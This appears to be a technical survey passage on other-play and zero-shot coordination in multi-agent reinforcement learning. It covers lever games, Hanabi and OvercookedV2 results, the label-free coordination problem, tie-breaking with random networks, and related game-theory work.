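A better objective does not guarantee that training will find its maximum. In the lever game, let $q$ be the probability that the partner pulls the 0.9 lever. Pulling that lever earns $0.9q$ on average, while pulling any of the other nine earns $(1-q)/9$. The 0.9 lever is better only if $q$ is above about 0.11. A partner that chooses evenly among all ten levers has $q = 0.1$, which is slightly too low, so agents that start this way can drift towards the other nine levers and stay there. Neither agent could then gain by switching to the 0.9 lever alone. The agents in Hu and colleagues'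 experiment did reach the 0.9 lever, so training can avoid this outcome.

### A comparison with domain randomisation

Hu and colleagues liken other-play to domain randomisation, in which designers vary details of a simulation so that a model learns not to depend on them. When training a program to recognise objects, for example, they might vary the camera angle. Other-play varies the labels so that agents cannot depend on them.

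Other-play differs from self-play because it gives each agent its own variation. If the program instead drew one colour permutation per episode and applied it to both Hanabi players, Bob would see a red hint whenever Alice gave one, whatever colour the game itself recorded. Their private code would work just as well as before, so the objective would be the same as in self-play.

### When the players are interchangeable too

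Treutlein and colleagues' version of other-play covers any number of agents and includes symmetries that swap players. Each agent's symmetry is drawn independently, so two interchangeable players can end up using the same trained policy, even though there is one for each player.

This can make randomness necessary. Consider again the two identical taxis that have to choose a destination, but change the rewards so that they earn 2 if they split up, 1 if both drive to work and 0 if both drive home. Each taxi follows one of the two trained policies, drawn at random. If $x$ is the average probability of driving home under these policies, the other-play return is

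$$4x(1-x) + (1-x)^2 = 1 + 2x - 3x^2.$$

The best value is $x = 1/3$, which returns about 1.33. Two policies that never randomise can only produce an $x$ of 0, 1/2 or 1, and the best of these returns 1.25.

Treutlein and colleagues note that modifying the game and applying any standard algorithm no longer works for this version of other-play, because an ordinary Dec-POMDP always has a deterministic optimal joint policy. They instead trained their agents with a policy gradient method, which can learn random policies.

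### The 2020 experiment in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues tested other-play in two-player Hanabi, using the 120 colour permutations as symmetries. They built on the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the best reinforcement learning method for the game. In some runs they added an auxiliary task from earlier work, which trained the agent to predict whether each of its cards was playable, discardable or still unknown.

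The experiments used four network architectures, with one or two ordinary layers before the recurrent layers and with or without a connection bypassing the recurrent layers. Training each architecture from three seeds gave 12 joint policies per method. Agents from these policies were then paired in every combination, and each pair played 10,000 games.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
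|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD + other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD + auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD + both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-play raised the cross-play score by 12.8 points and lowered the self-play score by only 0.04, which is within statistical error. Agents could therefore score nearly as well with the partners they trained with, without giving individual colours special meanings.

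A gap of 8.6 points remained between self-play and cross-play, partly because of the worst agent from the 12 training runs. Judging by the scores with and without it, this agent averaged only about 0.5 points with agents from the other 11 runs. It was probably the one that used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Cross-play also depended on network size. It was almost perfect between the three seeds of the simplest architecture, but agents learned different strategies as the networks became more complex.

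The auxiliary task alone raised cross-play scores by 15.1 points, more than other-play did, and used no information about symmetries. Hu and colleagues suggest that the task encouraged agents to act on what the hints literally revealed and on confident predictions about their cards. This is plausible, but the scores do not rule out other explanations. The task was also designed specifically for Hanabi, while other-play can be used in any game with known symmetries.

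Adding other-play to the auxiliary task improved cross-play by a further 4.4 points, but the improvement falls to 1.4 points when the worst agent in each group is excluded. With the auxiliary task alone, the worst agent averaged about 0.5 points with the others, compared with about 20 for the worst agent when other-play was added. Preventing such failures is valuable, but 12 training runs per method are too few to estimate how often they happen.

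Hu and colleagues report statistical errors of 0.65 points for SAD with other-play and 0.69 for SAD with the auxiliary task. These errors also need some caution, because each agent appears in many of the pairings behind the averages and one unusual training run can affect many results. Wolski and colleagues avoid this problem by using each seed in only one pairing when they estimate the error.

Hu and colleagues also trained agents in populations, where each agent plays with several partners. Two separately trained populations of four scored about 23.5 when agents played within their own population and 20 when they played with the other, although the training settings varied less than in the main experiment. The two populations still gave colours different arbitrary meanings, but their agents coordinated fairly well with each other because they seldom gave colour hints. In the lever game,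 a population could likewise settle on one of the nine equal levers and fail with a population that had settled on another.

The cross-play score of 22.07 points was a large improvement in 2020. In a small trial with 20 people, an other-play agent also did better than a self-play agent. Forkel and colleagues have since reached cross-play scores of about 24.45 by increasing the bonus for random action choices.

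### When the gap closes but the score stays low

A small gap between self-play and cross-play is not enough to show that agents cooperate well. *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested other-play in a guessing game with cards that each have a number from 1 to 3 and a letter from A to C. Two players, a hinter and a guesser, hold five cards each and can see both hands. One of the guesser's cards is the target, but only the hinter knows which. The hinter shows one of their own cards as a clue, and both players earn a reward of 1 if the guesser picks a card identical to the target.

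Ordinary self-play agents scored 0.85 with their own partners and 0.27 with others, about the same as random play at 0.28. Other-play agents scored 0.35 with both, so the gap disappeared, but mainly because they did much worse with their own partners.

Even 0.35 does not require communication. A guesser who ignored the clue and always picked the card they held the most copies of would succeed about 37 per cent of the time, because the hands often contain duplicates.

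The contrast with Hanabi probably comes from the meaning of the hints. A colour hint in Hanabi truthfully identifies cards of that colour, even after relabelling. In the guessing game, the rules do not connect the clue to the target. People would naturally show the most similar card, but showing the least similar one works just as well if both players expect it. Ma and colleagues found that one of their network designs learned to use the most similar card in some self-play runs and the least similar in others.

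### Agents with different interests

Other-play was designed for agents that share a reward. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues, 2026) extends it to agents with individual rewards. The paper simulates how opinions spread through social networks of up to 1,000 agents. At each step, an agent can guess whether the truth is 0 or 1, or stay silent. It sees its neighbours' previous guesses and may have a noisy private clue about the truth. Its reward is a weighted mix of being right and agreeing with its neighbours.

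Each agent $i$ has its own return $J^i$ and tries to maximise

$$J^i_{OP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[J^i(\phi^1(\pi^1), \ldots, \phi^n(\pi^n))\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of agents and each symmetry is drawn independently. The symmetries are to change nothing or to swap 0 and 1. A swap reverses the agent's guesses, the guesses it sees and its private clue, but leaves silence unchanged. The program draws one of the two for every agent at the start of each episode, and the agents train with IPPO.

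Other-play is meant to make the simulation realistic here. Agents rewarded for conformity could agree in advance to say 0, but real people facing a new question have no such agreement. In a test on a network of US Congress members, agents trained without other-play learned to always say 0, whatever their private clues indicated, and were right half the time.

Even with other-play training, some agents learned to say 0 whenever they made an initial guess, and relied on the random swaps to turn half of those guesses into 1. When Seier and colleagues removed the swaps for testing, the whole population said 0 again. The researchers therefore kept the swaps during testing so that the agents played the mixture they had been trained to play.

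Another convention appeared when agents were rewarded only for conformity. The truth no longer affected their rewards, so they could coordinate by following their private clues or by doing the opposite. The existing swap did not distinguish these two conventions because it reversed clues and guesses together. Seier and colleagues removed the private clues in this case.

When agents have separate rewards, there is no single return for all of them to maximise, so each learns to do as well as it can given what the others do. To test whether the agents had reached an equilibrium, where none could improve its reward by changing only its own behaviour, Seier and colleagues retrained three randomly chosen agents separately while keeping the rest of the population fixed. In populations whose rewards depended mostly on the truth, the retrained agents improved their rewards by up to 20 per cent on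 average, so those populations had not reached an equilibrium.

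## Whether other-play is the best rule for designers who share no labels

Hu and colleagues argued for other-play using the idea of a meta-equilibrium, a choice of learning rules in which no designer could raise the expected return by changing their own rule while the others kept theirs. They claimed that the best possible meta-equilibrium is for every designer to use other-play.

### The argument and its hidden premise

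Their proof takes only two sentences. Written out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. Designers can agree on a learning rule, but not on names for the states, actions and observations.
2. Without names, a rule cannot favour one relabelled version of a policy over another, so it must produce all of them equally often.
3. Each agent therefore plays the uniform mixture of some policy's relabelled versions, and other-play finds the mixture with the highest return.
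4. No rule open to all the designers does better, and a designer whose partner uses other-play can do no better than use it too.

In the lever game, step 2 excludes the policy "pull lever 1", because a rule that produces it must produce "pull lever 2" just as often. Step 3 then favours the lever worth 0.9 over a random choice among the other nine.

The trouble is in step 3, which assumes that only one mixture has the highest return. Suppose two policies, $A$ and $B$, tie for first place and are not relabelled versions of each other. The other-play return of $A$ measures how well its mixture does with itself, and the same goes for $B$. If one designer's training run finds $A$ and another's finds $B$, their agents instead earn

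$$J(\pi_1^{A,\Phi}, \pi_2^{B,\Phi}),$$

which appears nowhere in the objective and can be much lower. Self-play has the same problem with policies that differ only in their labels. Other-play removes those ties, but Treutlein and colleagues showed that others can remain.

### The label-free coordination game

To test the claim, Treutlein and colleagues needed an exact definition of sharing no labels. They define a label-free coordination game, whose players are the designers. It starts from a true game $D$ and has four stages:

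1. Each designer receives a copy of $D$ with randomly chosen names for the players, states, actions and observations.
2. Each designer applies a learning algorithm to this copy. An algorithm here is any rule that takes a Dec-POMDP and returns a joint policy, possibly at random.
3. The trained policies are translated back into the names used in $D$.
4. Each designer supplies the agent for one position, and the agents play $D$ together.

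With two designers using algorithms $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the payoff to both is

$$U^D(\sigma_1, \sigma_2) = \mathbb{E}\left[J^D(\pi^{(1)}_1, \pi^{(2)}_2)\right],$$

where $\pi^{(1)}$ and $\pi^{(2)}$ are the translated joint policies. The average covers the random names and any randomness in training.

The copies are isomorphic, meaning that some renaming turns one into another without changing any probability or reward. Suppose two players get a reward of 1 for pulling the same one of two levers. In a copy that swaps the numbers on the second player's levers, they get the reward for pulling levers with different numbers. A designer who trains on this copy gets agents that choose different numbers, and translating their choices back to the original numbering makes them choose the same lever. A symmetry is an isomorphism from a game to itself.

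The label-free coordination problem is to find the algorithm that gives the highest payoff when every designer uses it, in a single game or on average over a set of games. Telling everyone to "pull lever 1" doesn't help, because lever 1 may be a different lever in each designer's copy of the game. But an algorithm can still use anything that stays the same when the labels change, such as the size of a reward or the fact that a player has pulled the same lever twice.

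### Repeating or switching after a success

Even a very small game can produce a tie. Treutlein and colleagues' two-stage lever game is a version of the two-round, ten-lever game with only two levers. The players still see each other's first choice, and each round still earns 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch.

The levers are interchangeable at the start, so the players can only choose at random, which earns 0 on average. In the second round, each can refer to the lever it pulled before. Because the players are interchangeable too, they must follow the same policy. Let $s$ be the probability with which each repeats its own lever, which can differ depending on whether they matched. The expected reward in the second round is then

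$$\begin{aligned}
\text{after a match:}\quad & s^2 + (1-s)^2 - 2s(1-s) = (2s-1)^2\\
\text{after a mismatch:}\quad & 2s(1-s) - s^2 - (1-s)^2 = -(2s-1)^2
\end{aligned}$$

After a mismatch, exactly one player has to switch to the other's lever, because they miss again if both repeat or both switch. Nothing in the game singles out the player who should switch, and without labels they can't agree to meet at a particular lever. The best they can do is each toss a coin to decide whether to switch ($s = 1/2$), which gives an average of 0.

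After a match, the players can guarantee another by both repeating their choice ($s = 1$) or both switching to the other lever ($s = 0$). Half of all games begin with a match, so either policy returns 0.5 over the two rounds, the highest possible other-play return.

When an agent that repeats its first choice is paired with one that switches, they fail to match in the second round whenever they matched in the first. Their average return is −0.5. Renaming the levers doesn't help, because an agent that pulls the same lever twice still does so whatever the levers are called.

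An algorithm that sometimes learns "repeat" and sometimes "switch" thus maximises the other-play objective but does not solve the label-free coordination problem. If a proportion $r$ of its runs learn "repeat", the average return between separate runs is $\tfrac{1}{2}(2r-1)^2$. With an even split this is 0, no better than pulling levers at random in both rounds.

An uneven split also contradicts the claim that other-play is the best reply to itself. Two designers who both use an algorithm with $r = 0.6$ average 0.02. If one of them instead always trained an agent to repeat, they would average 0.1.

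Treutlein and colleagues suggest that ties of this kind, rather than poor optimisation, may explain why other-play left a gap of over 8 points between self-play and cross-play in Hanabi. The agent that used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card" fits this explanation. However, nobody knows the highest possible other-play return in Hanabi, so training runs with similar scores might be tied at the maximum or might have stopped at different policies below it.

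### Breaking ties with a random network

If several policies tie under other-play, designers could agree in advance on a way to choose among them, which Treutlein and colleagues call other-play with tie-breaking. The tie-breaking function scores every policy. The top-scoring policy must be unique, apart from differences that relabelling removes, and the function must pick equivalent policies in two copies of a game that differ only in their labels.

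Their practical version works like this:

1. The designer trains $K$ joint policies with other-play, each from a different random seed.
2. Each policy plays many episodes under random relabellings. The program rewrites the record of every episode so that it no longer depends on names.
3. A neural network with random weights turns each rewritten record into a number. All designers use the same network, and nobody trains it.
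4. The designer averages these numbers for each policy and keeps the policy with the highest average.

The program removes the names by replacing the first action a player takes with 0, the next new action with 1, and so on. A repeated action keeps its number. "Left, left" and "right, right" both become "0, 0", while "left, right" and "right, left" both become "0, 1". The network's output can therefore depend on whether a player repeated a lever, but not on which lever it pulled. The program also sums over all orderings of the players, so their numbering makes no difference.

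Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play with tie-breaking, in its exact form, solves the label-free coordination problem. The payoff it achieves is the highest possible other-play return:

$$\max_\sigma U^D(\sigma, \sigma) = \max_\pi J_{OP}(\pi).$$

No algorithm can exceed the maximum other-play return. Any algorithm's output can be combined into one random policy per player. For example, if an algorithm produces "repeat" in half of its runs and "switch" in the other half, its agents behave in a single episode exactly like an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two. Since the designers' copies have random names, the combined policy must treat all relabellings alike, so its return equals its own other-play return. Tie-breaking reaches the maximum because every designer selects the same policy up to relabelling.

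They also prove that no designer can gain by abandoning other-play while the others keep it. If one designer could raise the return by switching to another rule, everyone could raise it by making the same switch with a small probability, since two designers would rarely switch at once. This is impossible because other-play is already the best rule for everyone to share.

### The experiments with 320 policies

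Treutlein and colleagues tested tie-breaking in the two-stage game and in an asymmetric lever game with three rounds and three levers. In the first two rounds of the asymmetric game, the players earn 1 if both pull lever 1 or both pull lever 2, and otherwise lose 1. In the third round, only the first player's choice counts, and lever 3 earns 1 while the others earn nothing. Because of this third round, the players are no longer interchangeable.

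Agents can now assign different roles to the players, so they can always match in the second round. After a mismatch, the second player can move to the first player's lever while the first player stays. The best average total is 2, with 0 from the first round and 1 from each of the other two. Four policies achieve it, because the players can repeat or switch after a match, and either player can be the one who moves after a mismatch.

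For each game, the researchers trained 320 joint policies and divided them into ten sets of 32, each representing an independent designer. They repeated the selection with 20 different random networks. In the two-stage game, 51 per cent of the training runs produced one policy and 49 per cent the other. The table gives the average cross-play return for different numbers of policies per designer. Using one policy per designer amounts to ordinary other-play.

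| Policies per designer | Two-stage game (best 0.5) | Asymmetric game (best 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.03 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.90 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 1.96 |
| 32 | 0.50 | 1.97 |

Tie-breaking can fail when a designer has no policy of the kind the network ranks highest. In the two-stage game, this happens about one time in four with two policies per designer, but only one time in 256 with eight. The asymmetric game needs more policies because it has four kinds, and the rarest appeared in only 16 per cent of runs. A designer with eight policies would have none of that kind about a quarter of the time.

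Training also included a bonus for random action choices. In the asymmetric game, nothing the second player does in the third round affects the reward, so without the bonus each run could settle on a different pattern in that round. The bonus encouraged all runs to choose at random in such cases, which left fewer distinct policies to rank. It also kept a few runs from settling on inferior policies.

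These results confirm that the method works when there are a few exact ties. It would be harder to use in larger games because every designer would need to train many policies. The policies' returns would also rarely be equal, so the designers would have to agree on how close two returns must be to count as tied.

### Why a label-free agreement can still be arbitrary

Treutlein and colleagues do not consider their own method a good solution to zero-shot coordination. Agreeing on a random network is itself an arbitrary convention, since another network would have worked just as well. In the two-stage game, only 4 of the 20 networks selected "repeat", which the researchers considered the more reasonable policy. The other 16 selected switching levers after a success.

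The formal problem allows this because it only prevents designers from sharing labels. "Switch after a success" uses no labels, so designers can agree on it just as they can agree on an algorithm. But if they agree on arbitrary rules for choosing between policies, they have already done much of the coordination that zero-shot methods are supposed to make unnecessary.

Such an agreement could still be useful in practice. A central authority might recommend one tie-breaking function to all manufacturers, even though they could not train their agents together or use the same labels. Designers might also share a natural bias towards simple behaviour, which would favour "repeat" without an explicit agreement.

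The asymmetric game raises a different objection, because none of its best policies seems sensible for strangers. They all require one particular player to move after a mismatch. The first player has an extra task, but it comes later and moving makes it neither easier nor harder, so it doesn't seem to be a reason to make the second player move. Treutlein and colleagues would rather have both players choose between the two levers at random.

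If everyone repeats after a match, choosing randomly after a mismatch gives an average total of 1.5. Designers who fix in advance which player moves get 2 if they choose the same player and 1 if they don't. If these two outcomes are equally likely, the average is also 1.5. Random choice has the same average, but its result doesn't depend on guessing the other designer's decision. Random choice can never be the best solution to the label-free coordination problem, because tie-breaking earns 2.

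### Earlier work in game theory

Economists faced much the same difficulty decades earlier. Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory of how players should choose among several equilibria required that the choice not depend on the names of players or actions. The theory also covers players with conflicting preferences, and it always selects a strategy that every symmetry leaves unchanged.

Their broader definition of symmetry, which lets the levers be renamed in each round, removes the tie in the two-stage game. Swapping the names only in the second round turns "repeat" into "switch", so players must give both equal probability. They then earn 0 on average with any partner, instead of 0.5 or −0.5.

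As in the game with ten levers, the drawback is that players cannot build on an early success. Treutlein and colleagues point out that players could not even learn a code for messages, because a message's meaning would never carry over from one use to the next. Computing Harsanyi and Selten's solution would also be infeasible in large games.

*Learning How to Cooperate* (Haller and Crawford, 1990) studies how players with identical preferences should act when they face the same coordination problem repeatedly. When several equilibria are available, neither player knows how the other will respond, so they cannot simply choose an ideal pair of strategies. They can instead use an early success as a precedent, which then acts as a focal point. Sometimes they can benefit from risking an action that is worse in the current round to try to create a useful precedent.

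Haller and Crawford require players to treat indistinguishable actions alike, and to use the same strategy as each other if their positions are indistinguishable. This is essentially what equivariance requires when symmetries can swap players. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2017) argue that the definition needs refinement outside simple matching games, because players and strategies cannot always be checked for symmetry separately. For example, suppose two players earn 2 if the first chooses A and the second chooses B, 1 if they do the reverse, and nothing if they choose the same action. Swapping only the actions or only the players changes the rewards, but swapping both leaves them unchanged.

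Under Haller and Crawford's approach, two players facing three equally good levers each start by choosing one at random. If they match, they repeat that choice. If they miss, both switch to the lever neither has pulled. Either way, they are certain to match from the second round onwards. With the rewards of the two-stage game, this would earn 2/3 over two rounds, more than the 0.5 available with two levers. A third lever makes a first-round match less likely, but it gives the players a lever they can both choose after a miss.

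With two levers, the players choose at random until they match, and then they can either keep pulling the same levers or alternate between the two. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, objected that two rational players might not choose the same plan. Each could sensibly do its part in a best joint plan, but that guarantees success only if there is a single best plan. Otherwise the players need a convention for choosing a plan, just as they first needed one for choosing a lever. Treutlein and colleagues raised the same objection against other-play 25 years later.

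According to Goyal and Janssen, when the game continues indefinitely, there is a single best plan with three levers, and also with five if the players care little enough about later rounds. With two, four, or six or more levers, several plans tie for best. But with ten levers and only two rounds, the single best plan is to repeat the same lever after a match, because nothing distinguishes the other nine.

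Goyal and Janssen argue that partners in a long game cannot simply learn which plan the other is following, because any finite record of play fits many plans. A partner who has pulled the left lever five times may intend to keep pulling it forever or to switch next time. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule will eventually predict each other correctly, provided that their initial beliefs do not rule out what actually happens. Goyal and Janssen think this condition is unlikely to hold unless players already share an idea of which strategies are normal, because there are far too many possible ones.

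*An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* found that people sometimes used the best learning strategy, but mainly when the task was simple and they had little information. Irrelevant details and greater complexity could keep them from finding it, even when no other strategy was as good.

### A replacement for the label-free problem

Treutlein and colleagues propose a different version of zero-shot coordination. Designers may agree on high-level ideas for a learning algorithm, but not on details such as random seeds, parameters or code. Each then writes a separate program and trains an agent in a randomly chosen environment. For example, a designer could suggest "prefer simple policies", but could not send the others a particular random network for ranking policies.

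They admit that this version is vague, because nobody has clearly distinguished ideas from details. Even "prefer simple policies" is open to disagreement, since simplicity depends on how you describe the options. Goyal and Janssen illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. One player calls the two actions "top" and "bottom". The other uses the word "tottom" for what the first calls "top" up to a certain time and "bottom" afterwards. If both try to repeat the same action, they choose different actions after that time, and each may accuse the other of changing. "Repeat" is simpler than "switch" only for players whose words keep the same meaning from one round to the next.

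Treutlein and colleagues also suggest choosing whichever policy training finds most often. In the asymmetric game, 44 per cent of runs learned to repeat after a match and have the second player move after a mismatch, more than twice the share of any other policy. This method is easy to state, but the policy it selects may depend on the network and the training algorithm, which designers are not supposed to share.

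Later researchers have adopted parts of this proposal without settling what designers may agree on beforehand. *Expected Return Symmetries*, for example, restricts agreement on random seeds. Wolski and colleagues came closer to independent programming by comparing 11 variants of other-play, and they found almost no loss between variants.

Ties have proved hard to remove. *Expected Return Symmetries* trains agents with a wider class of relabellings than other-play does, but reports that this still does not prevent coordination failure in a game with two levers. It attributes the failure to its relabellings being limited to one-to-one renamings of actions and observations. Off-belief learning is instead designed to lead every run to the same policy, given a common starting point.

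*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) instead gives agents a signal that arises during the episode, based on what both are paying attention to. It argues that other-play can help only as far as the environment's symmetries allow, while shared attention can remain informative when there are no symmetries left to use. This could let partners choose between equally good options without agreeing on one beforehand, provided that they respond to the signal in compatible ways.

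## Where training under relabelling fails or becomes harder

Other-play discourages a convention only if at least one symmetry on the designer's list changes it. If none does, agents that use the convention get as much reward in other-play training as in self-play, so training doesn't push them to drop it.

### Conventions that survive every relabelling

Hu and colleagues studied their Hanabi agents' conventions by running 1,000 self-play games per agent and counting how often each hint led to each reply. The best agent trained with other-play alone mostly gave colour hints to tell its partner to keep a card, or to clear up what a following rank hint meant. Experienced players don't usually play this way, but the researchers found the agent easy to understand. Its worst partner was the agent that used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". When these two agents play together, a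 colour hint that the first gives to protect a card can make the second play a different card, which may lose the group a life.

Permuting the colours has no effect on the fifth-card convention because that convention ignores which colour the hint names. Suppose that colour hints only tell the partner which of five cards to play. There are $5^5 = 3{,}125$ ways to assign a card position to each colour, but only the five that assign the same position to every colour stay the same under all colour permutations. Other-play makes the other 3,120 unreliable, but two runs that each settle on one of the five at random would match only one time in five.

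Relabelling also fails to prevent codes based on ranks, since ranks are not interchangeable. Agents from two training runs could give the hint "3" different private meanings, and permuting the colours would not disrupt either code.

Larger networks may make such conventions more likely because they can represent more codes that ignore colour. This would explain why cross-play scores fell as Hu and colleagues made their networks more complex, although they trained only three seeds per architecture.

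Designers could use smaller networks, but these may play worse. Hu and colleagues' auxiliary task was more effective and raised other-play's cross-play score by nearly 7 points. Tie-breaking could also select one of the surviving conventions, but only if every designer had trained a policy that used it.

### When the list of symmetries is incomplete

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, built a version of Overcooked in which each cook sees only the nearby part of the kitchen, and often only one of them can see the recipe. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one costs 20. The researchers designed three kinds of kitchen:

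- In Grounded Coordination, the cook who knows the recipe can pay to press a button that reveals it to the other.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct and can use this to work out a code as they play.
- In Demo Cook, there is neither a button nor feedback, so the other cook has to infer the recipe from what their partner puts in the pot.

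There are two possible recipes, each using three pieces of a single ingredient. For other-play, the researchers used one symmetry besides the identity, which swaps the two ingredients. They trained ten joint policies per method and obtained these average cross-play scores:

| Kitchen | Self-play | Self-play with varied starts | Other-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 |
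| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 |
| Protocol Formation, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 |
| Protocol Formation, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 |

Other-play scored higher than ordinary self-play in all six kitchens, but in the first four its scores were close to 0, which is what two cooks would score if they delivered nothing, or as many wrong dishes as right ones. Other-play therefore prevented heavy losses in those kitchens but produced little useful cooperation. The same agents scored between 121 and 175 with their own partners, so they had learned ways of cooperating that strangers could not follow.

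Some of these may have been codes that still work when the ingredients are swapped. A cook can tell a partner which soup to make by putting the required ingredient on a counter, or by putting the other ingredient there. Either code works whatever the ingredients are called, but two cooks who use different codes will make the wrong soup. Gessler and colleagues saw self-play agents communicate by placing an ingredient on the middle counter.

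In the simple Demo Cook kitchen, many cross-play failures probably happened because agents met unfamiliar situations, which relabelling ingredients does little to prevent. The evidence comes from varied starts, a method in which agents train in self-play but start each episode from a situation that arose when agents from separate runs played together. This raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112. However, the method is not a fair competitor for zero-shot coordination, since the separate runs must play together to produce the starting situations.

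*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* reports a cross-play score of 116.8 for other-play in the same kitchen, up from 47 in the original study. In the original study, agents saw a map of the whole kitchen with everything outside their view blanked out, so they always knew the exact position of what they saw. The later study centred the view on the agent and cropped out the rest. The researchers found that with the original maps, agents developed additional conventions tied to fixed positions. For example, two cooks might agree to use an ingredient on one counter and avoid an ingredient on the next, and swapping the ingredients' names would not disrupt this convention.

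The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the studies also used different networks and training settings. The original study averaged over all pairings of 10 seeds, while the later one divided 12 seeds into separate pairs. Ordinary self-play also improved in the later study, from 36 to 104.2, so other-play's advantage over it was 11 points in the original study and 12.6 in the later one. Neither difference exceeds the statistical error. Most of other-play's improvement from 47 to 116.8 therefore has little to do with relabelling.

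Centring the view removes the coordinates that positional conventions depend on, without adding a symmetry to the list. This can help even in a kitchen with no mirror symmetry, but agents can still work out where they are from nearby objects, and some tasks may require exact positions. If a kitchen has mirror symmetry, designers can add the reflection to the list. Gessler and colleagues stress that designers have to do this separately for each layout, because no single set of symmetries fits them all.

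### Harder learning and lower self-play scores

Under other-play, an agent has to perform each behaviour under every set of labels. A Hanabi agent trained in self-play can learn different rules for red and blue, but in other-play a rule is useful only if it works for all five colours. An ordinary network is not built to treat the colours as interchangeable, so it has to learn to do this from many relabelled examples.

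Gessler and colleagues trained their other-play agents for 50 million steps, versus 30 million for ordinary self-play, and doubled the entropy coefficient, the weight of the bonus for random action choices. The other-play agents still scored lower with their own partners, for example 122 versus 154 in the simple Grounded Coordination kitchen and 149 versus 172 in the simple Demo Cook kitchen.

Agents can score lower in self-play even when learning has succeeded. In the lever game, other-play agents earn 0.9 instead of 1 because they give up a convention that unfamiliar partners cannot share. In the Grounded Coordination kitchens, pressing the button loses points, so agents that rely on it cannot avoid some loss either.

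In Level-Based Foraging, the loss is harder to explain this way. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play* used a version where two agents, who can see the whole 12 × 12 grid, have 50 steps to collect eight apples. Both must work on the same apple to pick it up. The symmetries are the grid's horizontal and vertical reflections. Agents trained with ordinary IPPO scored 0.356 in self-play and 0.229 in cross-play. Other-play narrowed this gap but also lowered the self-play score.

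Strangers could still choose a target without using left and right, for example by going to the apple with the shortest total distance from both agents. This rule is equivariant and usually singles out one apple, so the reflections do not seem to rule out good play. However, records of the networks' attention showed each other-play agent concentrating on its own surroundings. The agents did not settle on a common apple in time. Training probably failed to find a good equivariant policy, although the experiment does not establish this.

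### When the best policy has to be random

Some problems require random policies, which many learning algorithms cannot represent. Treutlein and colleagues point out that this limitation never matters in an ordinary Dec-POMDP, because some deterministic joint policy always achieves the highest return. With everything else fixed, the expected return is linear in the probability that one agent takes a certain action after a certain history, so one of the extreme values of that probability is at least as good as any value in between. Moving to the better extreme for every agent and history, one probability at a time, removes all the randomness without lowering the return.

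This argument fails when symmetries can swap players, because the same policy may then fill both positions. Expected return then depends on products of that policy's own action probabilities, so its graph is a curve instead of a straight line and can peak at a probability between 0 and 1. This is why the two taxis do best if each drives home with probability 1/3.

Algorithms that estimate the value of each action and choose the action with the highest value normally produce deterministic policies. Hu and colleagues used this kind of algorithm in Hanabi, where deterministic policies are not a problem because the colour permutations keep the players fixed. If the symmetries can also swap players, designers need an algorithm that can learn action probabilities, such as IPPO or another policy gradient method.

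Random relabelling can also hide that an agent's policy is not random. Suppose two players must pull the same one of two equally good levers. Under other-play, an agent that always pulls lever 1 scores 0.5, the same as one that chooses at random, so training favours neither. If researchers pair agents from two runs that each always pull one lever, and test them without relabelling, the pair scores 1 if both runs settled on the same lever and 0 if they did not. Testing with relabelling hides this difference because every pair then averages 0.5.

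Treutlein and colleagues therefore relabelled their agents during testing as well. They prove that this leaves the average cross-play score unchanged if the learning algorithm does not depend on the labels, and they note that it reduces the variation between pairs of agents. The two OvercookedV2 studies tested agents without relabelling, so their scores may vary more from pair to pair.

### When a clue resembles its target

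Relabelling can preserve some kinds of resemblance and destroy others. In the guessing game of Ma and colleagues, the hinter shows the guesser a card to indicate the target card. Other-play gives the guesser a renamed version of both hands and the clue. If the clue and the target are both 2B, the guesser might see both as 3A, but they still match. Agents could therefore use matching cards as well under other-play as in self-play.

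Even so, other-play agents scored only 0.35, compared with 0.28 for random play. The likely cause is that Ma and colleagues trained them with an ordinary feedforward network, which receives all the cards as one long input and has no built-in way to compare a clue with a possible guess. The network could learn the comparison when the task was simpler. With three cards per player, other-play agents scored 0.90 in cross-play if both players held identical hands, so that the hinter could always show an exact copy of the target. When the hands differed, they scored 0.55.

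Ma and colleagues proposed changing the network instead of the training objective. Their network takes the cards and a description of one possible action as input, compares them using an attention mechanism, and estimates the value of that action. The agent repeats this for every available action. In self-play, the runs split into two groups. One group chose the most similar card and scored 0.77 in cross-play among its own members, while the other chose the least similar card and scored 0.71. Agents from different groups scored close to 0 when paired.

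The score of 0.77 includes only the runs that learned to match similar cards. Over all runs, cross-play averaged 0.37, compared with 0.35 for other-play. The new network reduced the likely conventions to two opposite ones, but did not determine which one a run would learn. Ma and colleagues did not combine the network with other-play. Both conventions still work after relabelling, but matching similar cards earns more in self-play (0.82 compared with 0.72), so perfect optimisation would lead to it under either the self-play or the other-play objective.

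Agents in the similarity group could also infer the target from a hint that did not resemble it. Suppose the hinter holds 1B and 3C, the guesser holds 1B and 2A, and the target is 2A. The hinter shows 3C, which has nothing in common with either of the guesser's cards. The guesser can infer that the hinter would have shown 1B if the target were 1B, so the target must be 2A.

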